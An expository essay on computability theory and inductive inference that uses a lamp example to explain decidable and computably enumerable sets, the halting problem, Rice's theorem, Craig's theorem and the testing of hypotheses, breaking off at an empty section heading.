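# Computable and computably enumerable descriptions of hypotheses, and what a finite description lets an agent do

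## Programs, halting and the three kinds of set

A hypothesis is a claim that determines, or gives probabilities for, what an observer will see. Nobody can write out an infinite list of predictions, so a person or machine must represent a hypothesis about an endless run of observations with something finite, such as a formula or a computer program. A description is a finite string that picks out a hypothesis under a fixed way of reading strings. Two strings may pick out the same hypothesis but differ in what one can do with them. A program that computes the prediction for any given day is more useful than one that prints, in no particular order, the days on which something will happen. A formula may determine every prediction without giving a way to compute any of them.

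Computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, makes these differences exact. It grew out of work in the 1930s by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene and Alan Turing, who wanted a precise account of calculation by fixed rules. Its basic objects are sets of natural numbers. A simple example shows most of the connection between these sets and hypotheses about the world.

A lamp is either on or off at each of the steps 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deterministic hypothesis fixes the lamp's state at every step, so it is equivalent to the set of steps at which the lamp is on. Under hypothesis A, the lamp is on at the even steps. To state two more difficult hypotheses, B and C, we first need the idea of a program that halts.

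### Most hypotheses have no description

There are far more hypotheses about the lamp than there are strings to describe them. We can number all finite strings by listing them shortest first, and alphabetically within each length. Given any way of reading strings as sets of numbers, let Sₙ be the set that string n describes, or the empty set if string n makes no sense. Let D be the set of all numbers n that do not belong to Sₙ. Then D differs from S₀ on whether it contains 0, from S₁ on whether it contains 1, and so on, so no string describes D.

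This is the diagonal argument, which goes back to Georg Cantor. It works against any list, so the sets of natural numbers are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. The strings do fit into one list, so they describe only countably many sets and leave uncountably many without a description. Now suppose someone sets the lamp at each step by tossing a fair coin. Any one complete pattern has probability zero, and so does any countable collection of patterns, so with probability one the coin produces a pattern that no string describes. A richer way of reading strings can include D, because D's recipe is a finite text, but the same argument then produces another set that the richer reading leaves out.

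### Programs as numbers

The most useful way to read a string is as a program. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a computing machine by a table of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol it is reading on its tape. Turing rewrote the table as a string over seven characters, then replaced the characters with the digits 1 to 7 to get a number. His machine for printing 010101… has a four-line table and a 47-digit number, beginning 31332531173. Anyone can recover the table from the number. Turing concluded that the sequences a machine can compute fit into a single list. He also designed a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine and prints the same sequence, so one program can take another as its input.

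"Program n" will mean the nth program in some list of this kind. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because Turing's machines, Gödel's recursive functions and Church's lambda calculus all compute the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions that any finite mechanical procedure can calculate. Each of these functions has infinitely many programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* illustrates this with padding, in which adding a number and subtracting it again, any number of times, gives a different program for the same function.

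A total program halts on every input, while a partial program may run forever on some. The usual cause is an open-ended search, in which a program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until some number passes a test, and never stops if no number does. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that looks for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and prints one more digit for each pair it finds. No one knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program prints a last digit and then searches through larger numbers forever. It never repeats itself, so a check for repeating loops would not detect this.

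The theory has to admit partial programs if it is to include all the total ones. Some languages allow only searches whose limit is known in advance, so all their programs are total; the functions that logicians call primitive recursive are the classic case. But one can list the one-input programs of such a language as g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, and then compute the function whose value at x is gₓ(x) + 1. This function is total, but it differs from gₓ at the input x, for every x, so the language has no program for it. The same argument applies to every list of total programs that a program can generate. It fails when the list includes partial programs. Suppose program j runs program x on input x and adds one to the result. On input j it would have to return its own output plus one, which is impossible, so it never halts on that input. No program can decide which programs are total, just as no program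 can decide other questions about what programs compute.

### The halting set

A program started with no input either halts after finitely many steps or runs forever. The halting set contains the number of every program that halts. Under hypothesis B, the lamp is on at step n if program n halts and off if it does not. Hypothesis C reverses these states. Because every program either halts or does not, both hypotheses fix the lamp's state at every step, including steps where nobody knows what that state is.

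No program decides the halting set. Suppose, for contradiction, that some total program H takes a number n and outputs "yes" if program n halts and "no" if it does not. One can then use H to write a program q that takes a number p as input and does the following.

1. It writes out the program "run program p on input p", which needs no input of its own. Let p* be the number of that program. (This step is only text editing.)
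2. It runs H on p*.
3. If H outputs "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", q halts.

Since q is a program, it has a number, and we can run q on that number. It halts exactly when H outputs "no" for q*, that is, when q* never halts. But q* only runs q on q's own number, so q halts on its own number exactly when it does not. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Given any actual program that supposedly decides halting, the same construction also yields a particular program, q*, for which the supposed decider outputs the wrong answer or no answer.

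Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the proof in it. The word "halt" does not occur, and Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He did prove that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol, and the symbol problem converts easily into the halting problem. The familiar self-referential proof appears in Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he introduced numbered programs and the universal machine.

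### Deciding and listing

A set is computable if some total program, a decider, outputs "yes" for every member and "no" for every other number. It is computably enumerable, or c.e., if some program, an enumerator, lists its members and nothing else. The enumerator may run forever, list a member more than once and produce the members in any order. A set is co-c.e. if its complement is c.e., meaning that some program lists the numbers not in the set.

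Older books write "recursive" for computable and "recursively enumerable" (r.e.) for c.e. Soare, in *The History and Concept of Computability*, regards the field's older name, recursive function theory, as an accident of the 1930s, since recursion properly means defining a function's value from its own earlier values, which is different from computability. Computer scientists often say "decidable" and "semidecidable" instead. The word "semidecidable" fits because a set is c.e. exactly when some program halts on its members and on no other input. An enumerator for the set yields such a program, which takes an input n, runs the enumerator and halts if n appears. This program eventually confirms any member, but it runs forever on a non-member, so waiting never establishes that a number is not in the set.

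Hypothesis A is computable, since a decider need only divide by two. Hypothesis B is c.e., but the obvious way to list the halting programs fails. If one runs program 0 to its end, then program 1, and so on, the first program that runs forever blocks all the rest. The remedy is to run the programs in turns. In round r, run each of the programs 0 to r − 1 for r steps, and add to the list any that have halted and are not on it yet. Suppose that program 0 halts after 4 steps, program 2 after 2 steps, program 3 after 6 steps and program 4 after a million, while programs 1 and 5 never halt. The first six rounds go like this:

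| Round | Programs run | Steps for each | New on the list | List so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | empty |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | – | empty |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 4 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 5 | – | 2, 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 6 | 3 | 2, 0, 3 |

A program n that halts after t steps joins the list in round t or round n + 1, whichever comes later, so the list misses no halting program. The same method can enumerate any set for which some program halts on exactly the members, by running that program on all inputs in turns and listing each input on which it halts. After round 6, programs 1, 4 and 5 are not on the list. Program 4 will join it in round 1,000,000 and the other two never will, but nothing in the table shows this difference.

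If an enumerator listed an infinite set in increasing order, we could decide whether any number n is in the set by waiting until the list reached or passed n. The halting set is infinite and has no decider, so no enumerator can list it in increasing order.

Every computable set is both c.e. and co-c.e., because one can run its decider on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and list the numbers that get a "yes", or those that get a "no". Emil Post published the converse in 1944, that every set that is both c.e. and co-c.e. is computable. To decide whether n is a member, one can alternate between steps of the set's enumerator and steps of its complement's enumerator. Since n belongs to exactly one of the two sets, it will appear on that set's list after finitely many steps.

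The complement of the halting set is therefore not c.e. If it were, the halting set would be both c.e. and co-c.e., and Post's procedure would decide it. So under hypothesis C, a program can list the steps at which the lamp is off, but no program can list the steps at which it is on. This means one can confirm under C that the lamp is off at a given step, but not that it is on. The reverse holds under B, which differs from C only by swapping "on" and "off".

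Some sets are neither c.e. nor co-c.e. Suppose the lamp is on at step 2n exactly when program n halts, and on at step 2n + 1 exactly when program n never halts. The odd entries from an enumerator for the "on" steps would identify exactly the programs that never halt, as would the even entries from an enumerator for the "off" steps. Neither enumerator can exist, because the set of programs that never halt is not c.e.

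### Guesses that settle down

A program can still guess what that last lamp does at each step. It first guesses that the relevant program never halts, then runs that program and revises the guess if it halts. Each guess changes at most once and is eventually right. A set is limit-computable if some program produces, for each n, an endless series of guesses about whether n is a member, and the guesses change only finitely many times before settling on the truth. The program doesn't have to indicate when they have settled. Hilary Putnam, who studied such sets in 1965, called them trial-and-error predicates.

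All c.e. and all co-c.e. sets are limit-computable, with a guess for each number that changes at most once. Other limit-computable sets need more changes, and there may be no way to compute in advance how many.

Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that the limit-computable sets are exactly those that a program could compute with a halting oracle. An oracle, an idea that Turing introduced in 1939, is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle answers, in a single step, whether any given program halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Shoenfield's result as the limit lemma. To see why a halting oracle is enough to compute a limit-computable set, suppose a program produces guesses about whether n is in the set, and these guesses eventually settle. After each guess, we can write a second program that runs through all the later guesses and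 halts if it finds a different one, then ask the oracle whether this second program halts. If the oracle answers that it never halts, the current guess is final.

For the other direction, suppose that a program computes a set by consulting a halting oracle. The sth guess comes from running the program for s steps, with the oracle replaced by the list of programs found to halt by round s. The guess is the program's output, or "no" if it has not finished. A computation that finishes consults the oracle only finitely many times, so after some round the list is correct for every program it asks about. Once s is also large enough for the computation to finish, the guess stays the same.

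### Counting quantifiers

Limit-computable sets are near the bottom of the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts sets by the shape of the formulas that define them. "Program n halts" means that *there is* a number s such that program n has halted by step s. For any given s, we can run the program for s steps to check whether it has halted by then. "Program n never halts" means that *for all* s, program n has not halted by step s. "Program n is total" takes two quantifiers: *for all* inputs x, *there is* a number s such that program n has halted on x by step s.

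Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the levels this way. A set is Σₖ if one can define it by placing k alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is", in front of a computable relation. It is Πₖ if its complement is Σₖ, or equivalently, if the quantifiers start with "for all" instead. Consecutive quantifiers of the same type count as one.

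| Level | Pattern | The set of n such that program n… |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ (c.e.) | there is | halts |
| Π₁ (co-c.e.) | for all | never halts |
| Σ₂ | there is, for all | halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π₂ | for all, there is | is total |

A set that is both Σₖ and Πₖ is Δₖ. The Δ₁ sets are the computable ones, by Post's argument with two enumerators. The Δ₂ sets are the limit-computable ones. A limit-computable set has a Σ₂ definition, since a number n belongs to it when there is a stage after which all guesses are "yes". It also has a Π₂ definition, since n belongs to it when every stage is followed by a later one with the guess "yes". The two conditions agree because the guesses for each n eventually stop changing.

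There are infinitely many levels, because at each one a diagonal argument produces a set that belongs to the next level and to none below. Another theorem of Post's describes the levels in terms of oracles. The Σ₂ sets are those that a program could list with a halting oracle, the Σ₃ sets are those it could list with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that have a halting oracle, and so on. Turing's original problem, whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, has the Π₂ form (for every k, there is a step by which the machine has printed k digits). Hamkins and Nenu point out that it is strictly harder than the halting problem. Leike and Hutter note that the limit-computable sets are the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. Above that level, even producing a series of guesses that eventually settles requires an oracle.

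### Real numbers

A hypothesis that gives probabilities needs real numbers, which come in similar kinds. A real number is computable if some program, given n, outputs a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it. Turing's original definition asked instead for a program that prints the number's digits. Both definitions make the same numbers computable, but digit programs are harder to work with. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of adding 0.222… and 0.777…, each given only by a program that prints its digits. If the digits continue as they began, the sum is 0.999…, which equals 1. If the first pair of digits that doesn't add up to nine adds up to ten or more, a carry runs to the front and the answer must begin with 1.0. If that pair adds up to eight or less, the answer must begin with 0.9. No general procedure can tell from the two programs which digit to print first. With fractions and error bounds, a program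 can simply compute both numbers a little more accurately than the answer requires and add them. Two ways of describing the same numbers can therefore differ in whether they allow addition, as Turing recognised in a later correction.

Weaker descriptions drop the error bound. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, classifies them by how the approximations behave. A number is lower semicomputable if a program produces a sequence of fractions that never decreases and converges to it, and upper semicomputable if a program produces one that never increases and converges to it. It is limit-computable if the fractions merely converge to it. Hutter explains that an approximation from below gives a correct lower bound at every step, but not how far that bound is from the number. If the number is merely limit-computable, one has only a current value.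 That value will be close to the number once the program has run long enough, but one cannot know how long that is. If a number is both lower and upper semicomputable, one can run the two approximations side by side and stop when they are as close together as one likes, so the number is computable. This is Post's argument with a narrowing interval in place of a search through two lists.

For example, a program can start from zero and add 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for each n at which it finds the lamp is on under hypothesis B. After round 6 of the table, programs 2, 0 and 3 have halted, so the running total is 1/8 + 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.6875. Program 4 halts in round 1,000,000 and adds 1/32. The total never falls, so its limit is lower semicomputable. Chaitin's number, the probability that a program chosen at random halts, is a better-known number of this kind. The limit is not computable, however. Its binary digits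 are the states of the lamp, 1 for on and 0 for off, and they never end in all 0s or all 1s, because infinitely many programs halt and infinitely many do not. A program that could approximate the limit to within any chosen error could therefore work out every digit and so solve the halting problem. The corresponding number for hypothesis C is one minus this limit, so a program can approach it from above by starting at 1 and subtracting 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ whenever program n halts.

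Arithmetic does not always preserve these one-sided bounds. The sum of two lower semicomputable numbers is lower semicomputable, because the approximations to both can only rise. But the ratio of two positive lower semicomputable numbers, such as a conditional probability, is in general only limit-computable, because its approximation rises when the numerator's does and falls when the denominator's rises.

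## Choosing how to write a hypothesis down

So far, "computable" and "c.e." have described sets of numbers and, with small changes, real numbers. Writers on induction also apply them to notations, to whole classes of hypotheses and to the agents that use them. A phrase such as "a computable agent with computable hypotheses" therefore combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

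### Four things that can be computable

We can ask four questions about the lamp, and answering one rarely settles another. The first is whether the claim is computable, meaning that some decider correctly determines for every step whether the lamp is on. The second is whether the legal descriptions are computable, meaning that a program can tell strings that describe a hypothesis from strings that don't. The third is whether the class of hypotheses is listable, meaning that a program can produce a description of every hypothesis in the class and of no others. The fourth is whether the agent's procedure is computable, meaning that a program can carry out whatever the agent does with its hypotheses.

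Under hypothesis B, the lamp is on at step n when program n halts. B has no decider, but a machine can still represent it, because the enumerator that runs all programs in turns is a short program that the machine can store, copy and run. However, being able to read a description doesn't guarantee that one can compute what it describes, and B is uncomputable.

A class of hypotheses can fail to be computable even if every hypothesis in it is computable. For each number n, let hypothesis Hₙ be that the lamp is on at step 2n, on at step 2n + 1 if program n halts, and off at all other steps. Each Hₙ has a decider, because the lamp is on at only one or two steps and a program can store those in a table. But no program can list deciders for exactly these hypotheses. If one did, we could find out whether program n halts by waiting for a decider that answers "yes" at step 2n and then running it on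 step 2n + 1. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) uses a version of this example, due to Agarwal and colleagues, to show the same thing.

The difficulty disappears if we ask for enumerators instead of deciders. For each n, we can easily write a program that lists 2n, then runs program n, and lists 2n + 1 if program n halts. So whether a program can list a class may depend on the format of the descriptions.

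An agent facing this class can still be computable. If it predicts "off" at every step, it makes at most two mistakes whichever Hₙ is true, and it needs no list. Conversely, Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that an agent that averages over all computable probability assignments follows a rule that is not itself computable.

### Four formats compared

Learning theorists call the number of an enumerator a W-index and the number of a decider a C-index. Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses*, point out that no general procedure can decide from a W-index whether a number is in the set, and that none can decide whether a given number is a C-index.

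Berger and colleagues take program e to describe the set of inputs on which it halts, so every program is a valid enumerator. A program that halts on no input describes the lamp that is always off. The same programs can instead describe the steps at which the lamp is *off*, which gives a format for the co-c.e. sets.

Formulas of arithmetic can describe many more sets. Such a formula has one free variable x and uses only 0, "plus one", addition, multiplication, "less than", logical words such as "and" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all numbers" and "there is a number". Hypothesis A becomes "there is a number y such that y + y = x".

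| | Decider | Enumerator | Enumerator of the complement | Formula of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it can describe | computable | c.e. | co-c.e. | every set in the arithmetical hierarchy |
| Can one check that a string is legal? | no | yes, every program is | yes, every program is | yes, by its grammar |
| Can one confirm that the lamp is on at a given step? | yes | yes | not in general | not in general |
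| Can one confirm that it is off? | yes | not in general | yes | not in general |
| Can one tell whether two legal descriptions agree? | one can confirm disagreement only (Π₁) | one can confirm neither (Π₂) | one can confirm neither (Π₂) | harder than every level of the hierarchy |

The last row concerns whether two deciders agree. If they disagree, running both on 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal a difference, but no general procedure can confirm that they agree. For any program n, we can build a decider that answers "on" at step t if program n has halted within t steps, and "off" otherwise. It always gives an answer, and it agrees with the "always off" decider exactly when program n never halts. A procedure that could confirm agreement could therefore confirm that any never-halting program never halts, which is impossible because the set of such programs is not c.e.

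With enumerators, no general method can confirm even disagreement. Let Eₙ be the enumerator that runs program n and, if it halts, lists every number. Eₙ disagrees with an enumerator of all the numbers, and agrees with an enumerator of the empty set, exactly when program n never halts. So a general method for confirming either agreement or disagreement would again confirm that programs never halt. Even a halting oracle would not be enough to decide whether two enumerators agree, because asking whether a program describes the set of all numbers is equivalent to asking whether a program halts on every input.

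Formulas are even harder to compare. Let P be any sentence of arithmetic, such as "there is no largest prime". The formulas "x = x" and "x = x and P" describe the same set exactly when P is true, so a test for agreement between formulas would decide the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. This problem lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If it were at level Σₖ, every set that a formula defines would be too, since "n belongs to the set" is a sentence of arithmetic for each n. But for every k, some formula defines a set that is not at level Σₖ.

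### Converting and combining descriptions

A decider converts easily into an enumerator of its set or of the complement. An enumerator converts into a formula by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Kleene's work of 1936. Kleene defined a relation T(e, x, s), which holds when s is the code number of a complete record of program e halting on input x. Such a record can be checked mechanically, and T can be defined in arithmetic. The enumerator e therefore becomes the formula "there is a number s such that T(e, x, s)". The same formula with "not" in front describes the complement.

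Conversion in the other direction, from an enumerator to a decider, is not always possible. Some c.e. sets have no decider, and even for computable sets, which do have one, no program can convert every enumerator into a decider. This follows because a decider would provide an enumerator of the complement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* record that no program can convert every enumerator of a computable set into an enumerator of its complement. The enumerators Eₙ show why. Each describes either the set of all numbers or the empty set, and both are computable. If a program could convert each Eₙ into an enumerator of the complement, the new enumerator would list 0 exactly when program n never halts. Running all the new enumerators in turns would then list the programs that never halt, which no program can do.

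Formats also differ in how an agent can combine hypotheses. Given enumerators for two sets, a program can construct an enumerator for their union by running both in turns, or for their intersection by waiting for each number to appear on both lists. It cannot in general construct an enumerator for a set's complement. Deciders and formulas allow all three operations. With formulas, each operation takes only an "or", "and" or "not", but the resulting formula may give no way to find out whether a particular number is in the set.

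### Rice's theorem

An agent can write a hypothesis down in either of the two main program formats, as an enumerator or a decider. Every program is a valid enumerator, but an agent using one cannot in general confirm that the lamp is off. It could answer every question about the lamp with a decider, but it has no general way to tell whether a program is one. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 explains much of this trade-off.

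The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes. Two programs that halt on the same inputs with the same outputs must either both have such a property or both lack it. Being total is an example, and so is halting on input 7. Rice proved that no program decides a property of this kind, except in the trivial cases where all programs have it or none do. The proof turns any such decider into a decider for the halting set:

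1. Let b be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that b lacks the property. (If b has it, consider the opposite property instead, since a decider for one is easy to convert into a decider for the other.)
2. Choose a program a that has the property.
3. For any number n, write a new program n′. Given an input y, n′ first runs program n, which needs no input. If program n halts, n′ then runs a on y. Producing n′ from n is only text editing.
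4. If program n halts, n′ computes exactly what a computes, so it has the property. If program n never halts, n′ runs forever on every input, just like b, so it lacks the property.

A decider for the property could therefore settle whether program n halts, by testing n′.

An agent that stores its hypotheses as enumerators therefore has no program that can decide, from an arbitrary enumerator, whether the lamp is ever on, whether it is on at step 7, whether it is on at only finitely many steps, or whether the hypothesis is A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical example of checking whether a program correctly adds or multiplies.

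Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but individual cases can still be easy. For example, it is easy to prove that the program for hypothesis A always halts, because it only divides by two. The theorem does not apply to a program's length or to whether it halts on input 7 within a thousand steps, because programs that compute the same function can differ in these respects.

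Some properties of enumerators are undecidable, but an agent can still confirm them when they hold. If the lamp is on at step 7, for example, running the enumerator will eventually show this. By the related Rice–Shapiro theorem, if a property of the described set can be confirmed whenever it holds, then finitely many members of the set are always enough to establish it. An agent can therefore confirm that the lamp is on at three or more steps once the enumerator has listed three, but it can't confirm that the lamp is on at no more than three, because a fourth could always turn up later.

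### Why no list contains exactly the deciders

The diagonal argument shows that no program lists exactly the deciders, which is a stronger result than Rice's theorem gives for them. The same argument shows that every listable language of total programs misses some total function, so no program lists exactly the total computable functions either. For deciders, the argument reverses the answer instead of adding one. If a program lists only deciders, d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, then the lamp that is on at step n exactly when dₙ answers "off" for step n has a decider, but none of its deciders is on the list.

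Therefore, no procedure can confirm that a program is a decider in every case where it is one, since running the procedure on all programs, alternating among them, would produce the impossible list. Nor can any procedure always confirm that a program is *not* a decider. For any program n, we can write a program that ignores its input, runs n and then answers "off". This program fails to be a decider exactly when n never halts, and no procedure can confirm that for every n that never halts.

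Anyone designing a notation must therefore choose between leaving out some computable hypotheses and letting in some strings that are not deciders. Sterkenburg's 2022 paper takes the first option, assuming a system in which every code stands for a computable hypothesis. One of Sterkenburg's examples covers every lamp whose state stops changing after some step. A code for such a lamp gives the step, the lamp's states up to then, and its permanent state. This notation is easy to check, but it has no code even for hypothesis A, under which the lamp never stops changing.

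A notation that allows more programs could require each one to come with a proof, from fixed axioms, that it gives an answer on every input. A machine can check whether a description is legal by checking its proof. If the axioms prove no falsehoods, every program in this notation is a decider, and the diagonal argument applies again. It produces a lamp with a decider that the axioms cannot prove to be one. Someone who trusts the axioms to prove no falsehoods can see that this decider always answers, but the axioms themselves do not prove that they deserve this trust.

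The other option is to allow partial programs and list them all. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter explains why this avoids the diagonal argument. The diagonal program runs program x on input x and adds one. It can be on the list without contradiction because it never halts on its own number.

The drawback of this list is that some of its descriptions give no answer for some steps, and an agent working through it cannot in general tell these from deciders that are merely slow. A time limit does not solve the problem. If the agent computes a limit for each step and treats a late answer as "off", every program becomes a decider, so by the diagonal argument the resulting list misses some computable hypotheses.

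No program can fill the gaps, even for the diagonal program alone. Suppose a total program g gave the same output as the diagonal program wherever the diagonal program halts. Let k be g's number. Since g halts on k, the diagonal program also halts on k and outputs g(k) + 1. But g must give the same output there, so g(k) = g(k) + 1, which is impossible.

### Knowing that a program exists

A set is computable if a decider for it exists, whether or not anyone can identify it. The standard example uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. According to the web page *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*, published computer searches had found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture as of March 2026.

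Define a function that equals 1 on every input if the conjecture is true, and 0 on every input if it is false. This function is computable. If the conjecture is true, the program that always prints 1 computes it, and if not, the program that always prints 0 does. We can write both programs in a minute, but we don't know which one is correct. (The argument assumes that the conjecture is either true or false even if nobody can prove which. Constructive mathematicians reject this assumption, and would want to see the right program before calling the function computable.)

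The corresponding hypothesis, G, is that the lamp is always on if the conjecture is true and always off if it is false. We can describe G with a program that enumerates its complement, the steps at which the lamp is off. The program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and, if it finds one, lists every step. We also know that a decider for G exists, but we cannot tell which decider it is.

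Another lamp is on at step n exactly when 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes. We have a decider for it and can prove that the decider always answers, because there are only finitely many pairs of primes to try. But we don't know whether it agrees with the decider that always answers "on", because the two agree exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. If they do agree, an agent could test both hypotheses against the lamp for as long as it liked without learning that they were the same hypothesis.

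By the same reasoning, the answers to any finite number of yes-or-no questions are computable. For example, some program correctly decides whether each of the first million programs halts, because one of the 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of answers is correct. The halting problem is unsolvable only because it requires one program to answer infinitely many questions.

A family of functions or sets is uniformly computable if one program computes every member when given that member's number. Each hypothesis Hₙ is computable, but the family is not uniformly computable. Uniform computability is usually the relevant notion for an agent that has to find its descriptions rather than receive them from someone who already knows the answers.

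### Craig's trick

Scientists often state a hypothesis as a theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them logically. If there are infinitely many axioms, a finite description has to be a program that either lists them or decides whether a given sentence is one of them. The choice makes little difference, because any theory whose axioms a program can list also has a set of axioms that a program can decide. William Craig published this theorem in 1953, and Ketland explains it in *Craig's Theorem*.

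Hypothesis B gives an example. Take as axioms all the sentences "the lamp is on at step n" for which program n halts. A program can list these axioms, but none can decide which sentences are among them. In the table of the first six rounds, the halting programs appeared in the order 2, 0, 3. Craig's trick is to repeat each sentence as many times as its position in the list:

1. The lamp is on at step 2.
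2. The lamp is on at step 0, and the lamp is on at step 0.
3. The lamp is on at step 3, and the lamp is on at step 3, and the lamp is on at step 3.

Repeating a sentence doesn't change what follows from it, so the new axioms have the same consequences as the old, and now a program can recognise them. Given forty copies of "the lamp is on at step 5", it runs the enumerator until forty programs are on the list and checks whether the fortieth is program 5. In other theories, an original axiom may already contain repetitions, so there may be several ways to count the copies, but there are only finitely many and the program can check each one.

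The theory's consequences are still only c.e. The plain sentence "the lamp is on at step 5" follows from the new axioms exactly when program 5 is somewhere on the list. The program uses the number of copies to decide how far to run the enumerator, but the plain sentence may follow from an axiom with any number of copies, so it gives no such limit.

More generally, a program can list the consequences of any theory with computable axioms by generating all possible proofs and checking each one. If a sentence doesn't follow from the axioms, the program will search forever for its proof. This can happen even with no axioms. Ketland cites Church's theorem that, in a language with a single two-place predicate such as "is taller than", the logical truths are c.e. but not computable.

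Consistent theories that settle every sentence, by proving either the sentence or its negation, are an exception. Their consequences are computable by Post's argument, since searching for a proof of the sentence and a proof of its negation at the same time is sure to find one. The lamp theory does not settle every sentence. Program 1 never halts, so the lamp is off at step 1 under hypothesis B, but the axioms only state that the lamp is on at certain steps, and they imply neither that it is on at step 1 nor that it is off. Adding an "off" axiom for every program that never halts would capture all of B, but then no program could list the axioms, so Craig's trick would not apply.

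The trick also works on lists of programs. Suppose a program lists descriptions of some hypotheses. If we pad the kth description with k instructions that do nothing, in a form that a reader can recognise and remove, the padded descriptions form a computable set and describe the same hypotheses. One example is the class of lamps that stay on until step n and are off from then on, for every n such that program n halts. Sterkenburg uses a class like this, with n as the code for each lamp, to show that a set of codes can be c.e. but not computable. If each code also gives program n's position on the list of halting programs, the set of codes becomes computable. So whether the set of legal descriptions is computable or only c.e. may depend on a detail of the notation. Padding cannot help with a class that no program can list, such as the class of all total programs.

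Philosophers applied Craig's theorem to a goal of some logical positivists, who wanted to keep what a theory implies about observable things while giving up its claims about unobservable ones, such as electrons. The observational consequences of a theory with listable axioms are also listable, so by Craig's theorem they have a computable set of axioms that mention nothing unobservable. Hartry Field called this "bizarre trickery", since the new axioms explain nothing in terms of a few basic principles. The new axioms also depend on the old theory, because the procedure for recognising them has to generate the old theory's consequences. Ketland reports that few philosophers have adopted the method, and thinks it matters mainly for teaching.

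## Testing a hypothesis against evidence

On a simple picture of testing, often associated with Karl Popper, a scientist derives predictions from a hypothesis, compares them with what happens, and rejects the hypothesis at the first mismatch. A machine cannot test hypothesis B this way, under which the lamp is on at step n exactly when program n halts, because it cannot compute the predictions. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) asked whether a program can reliably test such a hypothesis by some other method. For a hypothesis that fixes every observation, the answer depends on how many different observations are possible at each step.

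### Verdicts on a growing record

A tester receives one observation per step from an endless sequence, which learning theorists call the data stream, so it has only ever seen a finite part of the stream. After each step it outputs "true", "false" or "no verdict yet". Kevin Kelly's 1996 book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* developed a framework for such testers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* mostly follows it. The framework identifies a hypothesis with the set of data streams on which the hypothesis is true. A tester is reliable if it succeeds on every stream that the agent's background assumptions allow. Kelly and Schulte point out that success on one stream would mean little, because a program that ignored the data and always printed the right answer would also succeed.

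| A tester can… | if, on every possible stream, it… | Matching kind of set |
|---|---|---|
| verify a hypothesis | eventually outputs "true" if the hypothesis is true, and never does if it is false | c.e. |
| refute it | eventually outputs "false" if the hypothesis is false, and never does if it is true | co-c.e. |
| decide it | does both | computable |
| decide it in the limit | outputs verdicts that eventually stop changing and are then correct | limit-computable |

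A tester that verifies, refutes or decides a hypothesis gives one final verdict, whereas one that decides it in the limit may withdraw a verdict, and nothing shows that the current one is final.

The last column gives the kind of set for which a program can test whether a number is a member to the same standard. The program gets no new data, but it can keep computing. Kelly and Schulte credit Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam with showing that the arithmetical hierarchy classifies both problems. A program can verify a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis is Σ₁, refute it exactly when it is Π₁, and decide it in the limit exactly when it is Δ₂. These classes are defined as they are for sets of numbers, except that the computable relation behind the quantifiers may also inspect a finite part of the data stream.

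Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, uses this parallel to argue for treating unsolvable formal problems like empirical ones, as inquiries that may reach the truth without any sign that they have. Philosophers commonly excuse someone for not knowing whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but not for not knowing whether a computer program will halt. Kelly finds the two cases much alike, since a program that has run for an hour without answering may still produce an answer in the next second.

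The table also makes Popper's asymmetry between universal and existential claims precise. An ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time can refute "all observed ravens are black" by finding one white raven, but she can't verify it, however many black ravens she finds. She can verify the opposite claim, that some observed raven is not black, but she can't refute it.

Popper required only that a scientific statement be capable of conflicting with some possible observation. Refutability is a stronger condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates the difference with the claim "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". A white first raven would conflict with it. But if every raven is black, the claim is false and no observation ever refutes it.

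### Verdicts that may be withdrawn

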